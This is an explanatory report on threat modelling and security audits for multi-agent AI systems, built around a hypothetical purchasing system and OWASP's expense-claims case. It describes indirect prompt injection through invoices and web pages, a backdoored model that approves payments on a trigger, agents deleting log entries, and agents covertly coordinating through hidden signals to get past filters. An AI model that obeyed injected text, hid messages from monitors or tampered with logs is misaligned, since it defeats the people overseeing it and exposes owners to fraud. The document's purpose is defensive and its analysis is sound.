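# Threat modelling and audit of security mitigations for multi-agent AI systems

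## Threats, mitigations, owners and evidence

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents that pass messages or share memory to do a task. Each agent is a language model with tools, which are software it can call to search the web, read a mailbox, run code or move money. There is no single agreed definition of an agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, loosely defines an agent in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user.

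Security engineers prepare a multi-agent AI system for attack by threat modelling. They write down what needs protecting, from whom, where an attack could enter and what they are assuming, and then choose measures against attack, called mitigations (or controls, in security standards). Afterwards, an auditor who did not build the system checks whether the mitigations exist and work. Sometimes a team agrees on a mitigation in a design meeting but nobody builds it, or somebody builds it but tests it only against attacks that are already out of date.

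### A purchasing system and its boundaries

A hypothetical company uses three agents for its purchasing. An employee asks for 40 office chairs by March, for under 9,000 euros. The request goes to an orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator sends a research agent to read suppliers' websites and customer reviews, then places an order from the shortlist it gets back. When the invoice arrives by email, a payment agent reads it and instructs the bank to pay. All three agents can read and write a shared file of notes about suppliers.

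A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. The purchasing system has at least six. The first is where an employee submits a request, since not everyone may spend 9,000 euros. The second is where web pages reach the research agent, the third is where invoices reach the payment agent, and the fourth is where payment orders reach the bank. The fifth separates the company from software it did not make, namely the models, the add-on that turns PDF invoices into text, and the updates to both. The sixth is between the agents, which makes it easy to leave off the diagram. The research agent reads the open web, the payment agent can spend money, and a note written by the research agent can end up in the text that the payment agent works from.

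How a team treats that internal boundary depends on whether it assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure, an assumption it may never write down. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system, stated that it assumed such flows were secure because the parts inside a boundary trusted each other. It drew eight trust boundaries, one of them around the orchestrator, and treated every flow that crossed a boundary as a possible attack path. This simplification is workable, but a team that applied it to the purchasing system, with one boundary around all three agents, would never examine the research agent's notes.

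### Five threats, and how they combine

A hostile agent acts against the system's owner because its operator wants it to, because somebody has taken it over, or through its own behaviour. For example, a chair supplier might build its sales agent to coax the budget out of the research agent before quoting a price.

A model is compromised if someone has tampered with its weights, training data or hidden instructions. The payment agent's model might behave normally for months, then approve any invoice with a certain reference number, whatever the amount.

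Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, a tool result or a message. *A2AS* (2025), an industry proposal for protecting agents while they run, gives the example of a legitimate-looking invoice with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas older software would have treated the whole invoice as data.

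Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party controls and presents as independent. For example, the owner of a supplier founded last week uses thirty accounts to praise it, and a research agent counts them as thirty satisfied customers.

A supply-chain compromise enters a system through a component made by someone else. In the purchasing system, the obvious candidate is the PDF add-on. An attacker could steal its maintainer's password and publish a malicious update, which the company's servers would install overnight.

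*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) groups threats differently, sorting more than thirty attack techniques into four domains: manipulated inputs, compromised models, attacks on systems and privacy, and weaknesses in the protocols that connect agents. The categories in any such list overlap, because one threat tends to lead to another. For example, a poisoned PDF add-on is hostile code, but it can also inject instructions, because the payment agent reads whatever the add-on returns.

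The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical scenario similar to the purchasing system. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. None of these steps requires an exotic technique.

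A slower attack chain could begin with Sybil reviews that put a fake supplier on the shortlist. The supplier's web page contains an injected instruction, which the research agent follows by recording in the shared notes that someone has already verified the supplier's bank details. A week later, the payment agent reads the note. A filter on incoming invoices would miss this attack because the instruction entered through the web page and the false record stayed in the shared notes. It therefore helps to file each threat under the boundary where it enters and to assess separately how far it could spread from there.

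### How to make a threat model

The usual steps in threat modelling, according to No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, are to define the system's boundaries, identify the assets, map the data flows and then list the threats. The order varies. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* puts assets first, and advises teams to describe the system as it actually operates and to distrust the simplified version in the design documents.

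The assets in the purchasing system are the money, the bank credential, the list of approved suppliers and the confidential budget. Microsoft also recommends deciding early what a system must never do. One such rule here would be that the system must never send money to an account that no human in the company has verified.

Engineers commonly map data flows in a diagram with four kinds of element: external entities (the employee, the suppliers, the bank), processes (the three agents), data stores (the shared notes, the supplier list) and the flows between them. Diagrams of real systems quickly become large. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied one company's system for turning customers' emails into market reports. Their diagram needed 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 flows, and only 3 of the processes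 used a language model.

The modeller draws the trust boundaries over the diagram, often as zones of low, medium and high trust. Agents are hard to place in these zones. The payment agent's location next to the bank credential puts it in the high-trust zone, but part of the text that influences its actions comes from whoever wrote the last invoice.

The threat model then has to describe the attacker. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a scale of attackers that runs from one person with a few days and 1,000 dollars to a state operation with a thousand specialists and a billion dollars. A firm buying chairs might reasonably plan for the middle of the scale, which covers insiders and criminal groups of about ten professionals with up to a million dollars. The description also has to specify what the attacker can access, because money and headcount do not determine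 that. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, assumes an attacker who can write to at least one thing the agent will read, try repeatedly, and learn only whether each attempt worked. The attacker can use a strong language model to compose the attempts, but cannot see inside the target model or find out which defence it has.

The last part is the list of assumptions. Ma and colleagues trusted the user, the model, the software that runs the tools, and the defence itself. They treated only the content that tools return as untrusted. These assumptions are sensible for a study of prompt injection, but a purchasing system's perfect score on their benchmark would be no evidence that it could withstand compromised models or poisoned add-ons.

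### STRIDE and the confused deputy

Most methods supply a checklist because people do not reliably find threats just by studying a diagram. The best known is STRIDE, named after the initials of its six threat categories. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote it for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. They distinguished three terms that people tend to confuse. A threat is anything that could harm the system, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes the harm possible, and an attack is what somebody does to exploit the flaw. Teams were to look for threats in the design first, then for vulnerabilities in the implementation.

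| Category | What happens | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone acts under a false identity | An outsider's message passes for one from the orchestrator |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without the right to | An attacker edits an account number in the shared notes |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an act because nothing traces it | No log shows which agent approved an order |
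| Information disclosure | Private information reaches the wrong party | The research agent reveals the budget to a supplier |
| Denial of service | The system becomes unusable | Thousands of junk invoices keep the payment agent busy |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | The research agent obtains the bank credential |

The STRIDE categories overlap, as an engineer conceded in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*. An injected invoice, for example, could count as tampering or as elevation of privilege. Sometimes a category is also too coarse. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), which audited the source code of programs that run agents, split tampering by whether the attacker's data entered where the program assembles the prompt or where it loads and calls tools. Those are different pieces of code, so fixing one does not fix the other.

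More worryingly, threat-modelling methods made for AI systems can miss well-known threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three such methods to the email-and-reports system and compared the results with a standard list of ten risks for language-model applications. The method built on STRIDE missed prompt injection. All three missed supply-chain threats and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task requires. The study covered only one system, and the researchers matched the results to the list themselves, so the exact coverage is debatable. Still, the two threats that all three methods missed are the main elements of the Australian procurement scenario. Newer methods such as MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers, are meant to cover more threats.

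Agents easily fall into a pattern that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user did not have permission to overwrite it, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing data.

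A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

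The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's example. A supplier has no right to draw on the company's bank account, but the payment agent does, and the bank checks only the agent's credential. A remedy like Hardy's would give the payment agent a token for each approved order, valid for one payee and up to a maximum amount, so that an account number in an invoice could not redirect the payment. Signing the payment would not give the same protection. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of Google's protocol for payments by agents, points out that signed payment mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced it, so a valid transaction can still be one the user never wanted.

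### The traceability record

A threat model usually ends in a long document. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers at one company, who wanted something easier to use, with templates, a link to the tickets they already work from, and clear ownership. A traceability record meets most of these needs by linking a threat, in one row, to its mitigation, the build phase, the accountable owner, the evidence and the residual risk.

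The build phase is the stage (design, development, integration and testing, release, or operation) at which people make or check the mitigation. The accountable owner is the one party that must answer for whether the mitigation is built and works. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigation is in place. The row for the injected invoice, shown vertically, could read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
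|---|---|
| Threat | A hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice makes the payment agent send money to an attacker's account (indirect prompt injection, entering by email) |
| Mitigation | Ordinary code between the payment agent and the bank refuses any account that is not on the supplier list. No agent can edit the list. A clerk changes an entry only after calling the supplier on the number already on file |
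| Build phase | Development; checked in integration and testing, and again at every release |
| Accountable owner | Head of payments engineering |
| Evidence | The reviewed code; a test with altered invoices, reworded after each refusal, with results read from the test bank's ledger; a monthly comparison of real payments with the supplier list |
| Residual risk | A wrong amount paid to a genuine supplier; a fake supplier that someone has properly put on the list; a clerk whom a caller deceives |

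The mitigation is deliberately outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, which apply a fixed rule, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that flag suspicious text, and advises against relying on detection alone. *A2AS* proposes several measures for its own invoice case, including tags that mark the invoice as untrusted and a rule that a human must confirm bank details. But it also acknowledges that employees cannot check invoice details at scale, and the Forum warns that people may click through such prompts. The record above involves a person only when an account changes, which is rare for most suppliers.

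Each mitigation must have exactly one accountable party. A row in the table can look complete without an owner, but the payments team may then assume that the bank performs the check, the bank may assume that its customer does, and the vendor of the agent software may treat it as a matter of configuration. Official guidance does not always make clear who is accountable. The Australian document groups its measures under designing, developing, deploying and operating, but addresses three of the four groups to two audiences each. The Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users. This list is accurate about who can contribute, but a clerk who finds an error in the supplier list still won't know who should fix it.

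A missing phase causes harm more slowly. Suppose the row says only that the check will be added "before launch". The developers connect the payment agent directly to the bank because nobody asked them to leave room for anything in between. By the week of the release, the easiest remaining option is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to beware of changed bank details. The protection then depends on the model following an instruction instead of on a rule enforced in code, although nobody decided to make that change.

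Without evidence, a reader can't tell how well a mitigation such as "we filter invoices for injected instructions" works. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter of this kind, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The filter blocked every attack in a fixed set, but 28.0% of attempts succeeded when they used an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. Five defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that agent, but only Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, held up against adaptive attacks. A supplier of PIGuard could truthfully report a perfect result from the fixed attacks, so "passed" alone is little use as evidence, and the evidence field has to name the attacks, the model and the date of the test.

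### Four levels of audit

An auditor can check whether the mitigation in the invoice record is in the design, is in the code, withstands testing, and works in operation. Passing one of these four checks does not show that the mitigation will pass the next.

Auditing at the design level takes an afternoon. The auditor reads the diagram and confirms that every route from the payment agent to the bank passes through the check. This is also the natural time to ask whether the threat model has the right boundaries. A design-level audit can't establish anything about the software the company runs.

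An auditor has to trace those routes in the code. For example, payments in foreign currency might go through an older function that never calls the check. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* shows what the auditor needs to record for each threat: the boundary, the data that crosses it, the privileged operation behind it, and the component that stands between the data and the operation. Its table has no column for a responsible person, so the traceability record adds one.

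Testing is the easiest level of evidence to misread, although it looks the most convincing. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks and try them out, on 46 scenarios in ten real agent applications. Success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%, and the four services together broke 18 of the scenarios. For the other 28, the results don't show whether the agents resisted or the services were not good enough to find the weakness. An auditor of the purchasing system can partly resolve this uncertainty by running the same invoices with the payee check switched off. If money moves only when the check is off, the attacks were real and the check stopped them.

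Zhou and colleagues also judged success by the state of the application rather than the agent's report, which may include payments the agent never made or omit ones it did. Ma and colleagues found that injections succeeded far more often when the user let the content determine which action to take. A test in which employees always write "pay invoice 4471, 8,600 euros" will therefore underestimate the risk to a system whose real users write "please deal with the inbox".

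Once the system is in operation, the evidence should show whether the mitigation is still in place and working. Logs, the obvious source, are misleading in a confused-deputy attack because each entry shows an authorised agent doing something it has the right to do. The Australian guidance recommends keeping agents from writing to the logs and comparing what agents report with independent monitoring. For the invoice record, the best independent source is probably the bank statement, checked against the supplier list each month.

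Hardy's compiler is a good argument for repeating reviews. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and a reviewer at the time would rightly have passed it. It became dangerous later, when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. Hardy wrote that noticing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

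## OWASP's threat model of an expense-claims system

An expense-claims system is one of three worked cases in the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, an open community that publishes free security guidance. As with a supplier's invoice, someone who wants money sends a document, and an agent with the power to release the money reads it. The guide applies OWASP's earlier list of agent threats to whole systems. Its other two cases are ElizaOS, software for agents that trade on blockchains, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. An online playbook later turned the guide into a repeatable procedure. The playbook's chapter *Case Studies* presents all three cases as plausible scenarios, not real incidents.

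The expense agent looks up the company's rules through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the policy documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and stores the embeddings in a vector database. When the agent has a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and passes them to the language model. The agent then calls a tool that approves or rejects the claim, and a human reviewer spot-checks a sample of the decisions. Despite the guide's title, this system has only one agent, so it is more useful for examining models, data and tools than for examining how agents interact.

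### Seven layers

The guide uses MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method Huang (2025) had introduced two months earlier in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Huang argued that STRIDE and five other established methods dealt poorly with agents' unpredictability, attacks on machine learning and interactions between agents. A team using MAESTRO sorts a system's parts into seven layers, lists the threats to each layer, and then looks for threats that pass between layers.

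The table below takes its threats from *Case Studies* and its mitigations from the playbook's *Mitigation Catalog*.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Threat to the expense system | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The language model and the interface for calling it | The model approves a receipt on one submission and flags it on the next | Model settings that reduce random variation |
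| 2. Data operations | Document stores, vector databases, prompt templates | The agent applies an old policy because nobody re-indexed the database after an update | Automatic re-indexing when a policy document changes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Tools, workflow logic, limits on autonomy | The agent jumps from gathering data to approval and skips validation | Code that enforces the order of the steps |
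| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Servers, networks, cloud permissions | A developer leaves the agent's password for the accounting system in a code repository | A secrets manager, automatic password changes, scans of repositories |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, dashboards, human review | A compromised agent deletes selected log entries and leaves the rest | Append-only logs whose entries are cryptographically chained |
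| 6. Security and compliance | Access rights, policy enforcement, regulation | The policy engine applies a default limit instead of the one for the claimant's department | A check of every action against policy before it runs |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, outside services, other agents | None listed | None listed |

Most of these threats are faults that can occur without an attacker, but a dishonest employee could learn to exploit them, for example by resubmitting a rejected receipt until the model approves it. Settings that reduce variation in the model's output make this harder, but they also make the model repeat its mistakes more consistently. Ordinary code that detects resubmitted receipts would probably be more effective.

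A second threat in Layer 2 does involve an attacker. An employee words a claim to resemble an approved category, and the search returns a permissive passage of the policy. The catalogue's mitigations are to clean up search queries and log which passages they return. Cleaning is a weak defence here because the words "client workshop with refreshments" are not malformed. The log is more useful because a reviewer can compare the passage with the receipt.

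In the layer 5 mitigation, each log entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous entry. Deleting an entry therefore breaks the chain at that point. The chain stays intact if an agent never writes the entry, so the catalogue also includes a completeness check, which compares the log with events recorded in other systems. For expenses, an auditor could match every payment in the bank statement to a logged approval.

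None of the threats listed for the expense case belongs in layer 7. This fits a system with a single agent, but it also means that the example gives readers no practice with hostile agents or false identities. Huang's original article puts both in layer 7, along with fake ratings that promote malicious agents.

The layers also vary between versions of MAESTRO. In layer 6, Huang assumes that AI agents do security work and lists threats to those agents, such as poisoned training data. In the playbook's *MAESTRO Layers*, layer 6 covers access rights, credentials and compliance rules for the whole system. An auditor who reads "layer 6 reviewed" should find out which version the team used.

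### How an invented rule becomes company policy

The playbook's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* follows one failure through three layers of the expense system. The company requires a receipt for any expense over 25 dollars. While reasoning about a claim, the model invents a rule, with a section number, that expenses under 1,000 dollars need no receipt (layer 1). The agent's working memory feeds back into the retrieval system, so the invented rule ends up among the genuine policy passages, with nothing to mark it as the model's output (layer 2). An employee then claims 950 dollars without a receipt. The agent searches for the receipt requirements, retrieves the false rule and calls the approval tool, which pays without waiting for a human (layer 3).

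The company would still have paid the claim even if a different specialist had checked each part and all four had done their jobs. The model specialist would have noted that models sometimes invent things and recommended validating their output. The data specialist would have protected the database against outsiders, without considering that the model itself could add false documents. The specialist in agent software would have confirmed that the agent called the right tool with valid parameters. The person spot-checking decisions would have seen an approval that cited a rule.

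According to *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, no single-layer analysis would have discovered the complete chain. That is true of the four checks it describes, but an analyst could find the fault without the seven layers, as long as they followed the data from one component into the next. A plain data-flow diagram would show an arrow from the agent's memory to the policy database, and anyone checking who can write to that database would find the problem.

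No one attacks the system in this scenario, but an attacker could probably use the same route. An employee might write the false rule into a claim's description, and it would then pass through the agent's memory into the database. This would be delayed indirect prompt injection, much like the false note about bank details in the purchasing system.

Testing for the fault by repetition takes many runs. In the playbook's illustrative example, the model states the correct policy 99 times and the false one once. At that rate, if each run is independent, an auditor who asks about receipts 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99^100). It takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. A quicker test is to put the false rule into the agent's memory by hand, submit a 950-dollar claim without a receipt, and see whether money leaves the test account. This shows whether the rest of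 the system would stop a false rule, but not how often the model invents one.

The choice of mitigation depends on how the false rule gains support. In *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, the agent's memory writes the rule into the policy database, so making the database read-only for the agent would break the chain. This would not help in the version summarised in *Case Studies*, where the model invents the rule and retrieval returns genuine content that only appears to support it. Placing code in front of the approval tool to reject any claim over 25 dollars without a receipt stops both versions. It also follows the playbook's principle that preventive controls should not depend on the model complying.

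### Ten phases, and where the evidence comes from

The playbook's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has ten phases. In the first six, a team describes the business, the architecture, the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and the movement of valuable data, then compiles a register of threats. All six phases produce documents. The trust-boundary phase requires the team to verify whether each crossing point checks the caller's identity and permissions, so it could also produce some evidence if the team tests the crossing points instead of only reading about them.

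Phase 7 is mitigation planning. For each threat, the team looks for measures of four types: preventive, detective (which reveal an attack), corrective (which repair the damage) and deterrent. Every critical or high-severity threat needs at least one preventive and one detective measure, and the team flags any threat with only one mitigation. It also records each measure as implemented, in progress, merely identified or rejected, though at this stage "implemented" means only that the team believes the measure is in place.

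To decide what to build first, the team uses a formula:

priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) ÷ cost

The playbook gives grades such as "high" and "low" but no numbers for them, and its priority formula can rank a medium threat above a critical one. Suppose severity and likelihood run from 1 to 4, cost runs from 1 to 3, and a completely missing mitigation has a gap of 1. A critical threat that is possible and expensive to fix scores 4 × 2 × 1 ÷ 3, or about 2.7. A medium threat that is likely and cheap to fix scores 2 × 3 × 1 ÷ 1, or 6. This ranking conflicts with the same passage, which gives the highest priority to severe threats without mitigations. The roadmap in phase 10 partly corrects this by setting a 30-day deadline for critical threats whose mitigations are missing, whatever the cost.

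In phase 8 the team checks the source code against the planned mitigations. For each mitigation, the team identifies the files that should contain it, classifies it as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented, and cites the functions and line numbers. The team also looks for warning signs such as passwords in the code, comments that postpone security work, and error handling that silently discards errors. For the expense system, a reviewer would look for the function that enforces validation before approval and for any other function that can reach the approval tool.

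Often the team has no code to read because the company bought the agent from a vendor. Under the playbook, the team then skips phase 8 and treats every mitigation as planned unless the vendor's attestations or an outside audit provide evidence that it exists. This rule is sensible because it keeps buyers from listing controls as implemented on the basis of a sales brochure, although a vendor's attestation may not be much more reliable.

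Only Phase 8 is devoted to producing evidence about the software, and that evidence is limited to the code and its configuration. The team assesses whether tests cover the security functions, but none of the ten phases consists of attacking the running system. The *Mitigation Catalog* does include penetration testing, but as a deterrent, on the grounds that publishing the schedule and results will discourage casual attackers. Measured against the four levels of audit, the playbook is thorough on design and good on code, but it omits most of the testing.

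In phase 9 the team estimates the residual risk of each threat from its severity and likelihood, the effectiveness of the mitigations, and the code findings from phase 8. It then classifies the risk as mitigated, accepted, transferred to another party (such as an insurer) or deferred. Every accepted or deferred risk must have a named owner, and owners should come from the business side as well as the technical staff. The team reviews critical risks monthly, high ones quarterly, medium ones twice a year and low ones annually. A signed acceptance is good evidence that a particular person knew about a risk and agreed to bear it, but not that the risk is as small as the team estimated.

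A risk owner also differs from the accountable owner of a mitigation. If the finance director accepts the risk that some small claims are false, that doesn't make the director responsible for the receipt check. The requirement for a named owner covers only accepted and deferred risks, although the risk register has an owner column for every risk. Once the receipt check works, the team can mark the risk as mitigated, which doesn't require a named owner. If a developer later adds a mobile claims form that bypasses the check, it may be nobody's job to notice. The playbook's *Overview* warns that responsibility for a harmful decision becomes even harder to trace when agents delegate to one another.

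In Phase 10, the team writes the final report, an executive summary and the roadmap, which assigns each remaining repair to a responsible team. It also lists events that should reopen the threat model, such as new agents, new tools and security incidents, and schedules a review at least every quarter. The playbook's list omits new permissions for existing agents, although that is the kind of change that made Hardy's compiler dangerous. The *Mitigation Catalog* includes alerts on permission changes, so a team could use those alerts to trigger a review.

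### Microsoft's arrangement by type of attack

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* covers a product, open-source software that enforces rules on agents while they run, instead of a whole business system. The toolkit has four main packages: Agent OS checks actions against policy, AgentMesh handles identity and trust between agents, Agent Runtime isolates agents and can shut them down, and Agent SRE monitors them and contains failures. The document draws four trust boundaries, which separate an agent from people, other agents, tools, and the platform that builds and publishes the software. It lists example risks and mitigations under the six STRIDE categories.

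A second table sets six threats against the four packages, showing which packages must stop each one. For identity spoofing, the entry for Agent OS is "N/A", while AgentMesh supplies signed identities and a handshake in which agents prove who they are. A customer who installs only Agent OS can therefore see that it does not prevent impersonation. A MAESTRO model is less helpful here because its layers show where a fault lies, but not which product or team has to prevent it.

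The STRIDE arrangement is worse at showing sequences. In the expense case, nobody impersonates anyone, the agent has permission to approve claims, and its tool call is correct. Tampering is the closest category, but Microsoft's example of it is someone altering policies, logs or software. Here the model corrupts its own reference material by accident. Microsoft acknowledges in its list of residual risks that the toolkit governs tool calls but not the documents and context that agents consume and pass on. A reader who looked only at the six STRIDE categories would miss this.

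Several practitioner reports make the same criticism of STRIDE. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a code scanner that used a variant of STRIDE. The scanner would flag a database query as a possible attack route, but did not trace the query's contents back through a model's tool call to user input that had crossed three trust boundaries unchecked. Its developers say that adding MAESTRO's layers changed what it could detect, but they report on their own tool and do not compare methods on a common set of systems. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, also faults STRIDE for missing multi-step attacks, but proposes tracing malicious input through five zones and drawing threats from existing lists such as OWASP's. If five zones work as well as MAESTRO's seven layers, the benefit probably comes from tracing the input.

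The most useful part of Microsoft's document for an auditor is its list of ways to install the toolkit and get no protection from it. The list came from an outside analysis by Periculo. The toolkit allows every action if no policy files are loaded, and "permissive" mode also allows everything by default. If a tool is registered under an unexpected name, rules that refer to it by its usual name do not apply. A developer can also import the governance module without configuring it, so the code looks governed when it is not.

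This last case could mislead a reviewer in phase 8 of the MAESTRO process, who might look for the policy check in layer 6, find the import, note the line number and mark the mitigation as implemented. Microsoft recommends strict mode, which blocks anything that a rule does not expressly allow, and supplies commands that verify whether enforcement is on. For the expense system, a more direct check is to have the agent attempt a forbidden approval in a test environment.

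### Threats between agents, and the proposal to add them

In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed 17 additional classes of threats that arise when agents interact, in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They judged that the OWASP guide covered seven of these only in part and ten not at all.

One of the ten is unsafe escalation through delegation, in which an agent gains powers through the way the system passes on permissions. Suppose the company splits the expense agent into a verifier, which checks claims, and an executor, which pays them. If the verifier inherits the executor's permissions, it can pay claims itself without anyone stealing a password, which defeats the purpose of the split. The *Mitigation Catalog* already addresses this with the rule that no single role may both approve and execute a payment. An auditor can test the rule by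 giving the verifier a payment instruction and checking that the payment system refuses it.

Covert coordination is harder to deal with. In the proposal's example, a planning agent and a verifier gradually develop a shared signal that gets their messages past a filter, which looks only for explicit phrases. The guide's ElizaOS case does include a form of joint action called "emergent collusion", in which trading agents that react to the same market signals accidentally crash a price. That requires no hidden messages, so monitoring trades could reveal it, but a private code might look like ordinary text.

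A backdoor spread over several agents combines this problem with a compromised model. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe an agent built on an open-weight model with a concealed ability to hide messages in ordinary text, which other agents built on the same model could read. Each agent might pass its own review, since the harmful behaviour appears only when copies of the model communicate. They also describe a variant without a backdoor, in which an attacker divides a forbidden task among agents so that each one's share looks harmless.

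The proposal gives each class a short description and an example, but no measurements of how often such failures occur or how well any mitigation works. Some classes also overlap with the guide's own material. The researchers write that the guide treats a model's fabrications as isolated events, but the playbook's version of the expense case follows a fabrication through three layers. However, that case does not include a second agent that accepts the first agent's fabrication as true.

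Their suggestions for testing would fill part of the gap in the playbook. A team could delay or corrupt messages between agents and see whether the system recovers. It could also plant false information in one agent and measure how far it spreads through different networks of agents, as researchers had done with the NetSafe framework. Another suggestion is to let the agents interact for, say, 100 steps while analysts watch for unexpected behaviour. Such a simulation might reveal a crude signal, but finding nothing would be weak evidence against a well-hidden one.

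OWASP does not appear to have adopted the proposal as a whole. The multi-agent guide is still at version 1.0, and OWASP's *Resources Library* lists many documents from 2026 but no second edition of the guide. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most critical risks, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. The list includes identity and privilege abuse, where unsafe delegation would fit most naturally.

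The November 2026 guides partly overlap with the proposal. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) covers identity and access controls, supply-chain security and assurance testing for single-agent and multi-agent systems. The new data-security guides include ways to track where data came from and to limit what an agent can retrieve, both of which are directly relevant to the false expense rule (OWASP, *Whitepapers/Guides*). OWASP's descriptions of these guides mention neither covert coordination nor backdoors shared between agents, so a team that worries about either should add it to its own threat register. In June 2026 OWASP also formed an Agentic Research Council to connect academic work with security practice, which gives proposals of this kind a more regular route into OWASP's guidance (Poireault, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*).

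## Who answers for each part: the Coalition for Secure AI's framework

A purchasing system usually has several makers: one firm trained the model, another rents out the servers, a third publishes the software that runs the agents, and the company using the system has joined the pieces together. OWASP's playbook calls for named risk owners but gives little help with choosing among several firms. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open that began in July 2024, has tried to settle in advance which firm is responsible for each part. According to its *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, CoSAI has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. These companies sell many of the parts, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in who is held responsible.

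### The Risk Map

CoSAI's Risk Map links threats to mitigations. Google gave the coalition the original data in September 2025 (CoSAI, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). Google had divided everyone who might implement a mitigation into model creators and model consumers, but CoSAI's list of controls now uses eight roles, called personas.

The map consists of four data files, for components, risks, controls and personas. Each control's entry lists the risks it addresses, the components it protects and the personas concerned. The files are in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. When somebody edits a file, software redraws the diagrams and checks that the cross-references still match.

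One of the risks is the confused deputy in delegation between agents, a modern version of Hardy's compiler. The map offers a control for it, "agent permissions", under which an agent acting for a caller must check the caller's authority. Each handover narrows that authority to what both the caller and the agent may do. If the research agent, which may not make payments, asks the payment agent to pay a supplier, the payment agent should refuse.

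The entry links this control to the agent's reasoning core, tools, memory and retrieved documents, and to the development and runtime stages of the life cycle. It also lists two personas, the provider of the agent software and the application developer.

A team could copy the threat, the mitigation and the build phase from the map into a traceability record, but it would still have to choose between two possible owners. CoSAI says personas define who owns a control, but the entry for input validation, one of the controls against prompt injection, lists four personas. The automatic checks can catch a control that refers to a risk missing from the files, but not a control that nobody has built. They evidently don't cover the map's introduction either, which still gives the number of personas as seven.

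### Five layers and one accountable party

The governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May 2026. Cloud companies have long published shared responsibility models to tell customers which security tasks they must handle themselves. CoSAI's framework has five layers, where earlier models for AI had three.

| Layer | In the purchasing system | Personas |
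|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Business and Usage | The spending rules, and the employee who asks for chairs | AI system users; AI system governance |
| 2. AI Information | The supplier list and the shared notes | Data provider |
| 3. AI Application | The three agents and their tools | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider |
| 4. AI Platform | The rented servers and the service that runs the model | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agentic platform and framework provider |
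| 5. AI Model Provider | The model and its training data | Model provider |

A persona is a role, so one firm can have several. The company buying chairs is both a user and a governing body. It is also the application developer if its own staff wrote the agents. In that case, "application developer" is not specific enough for a traceability record, which needs the name of a team or a person.

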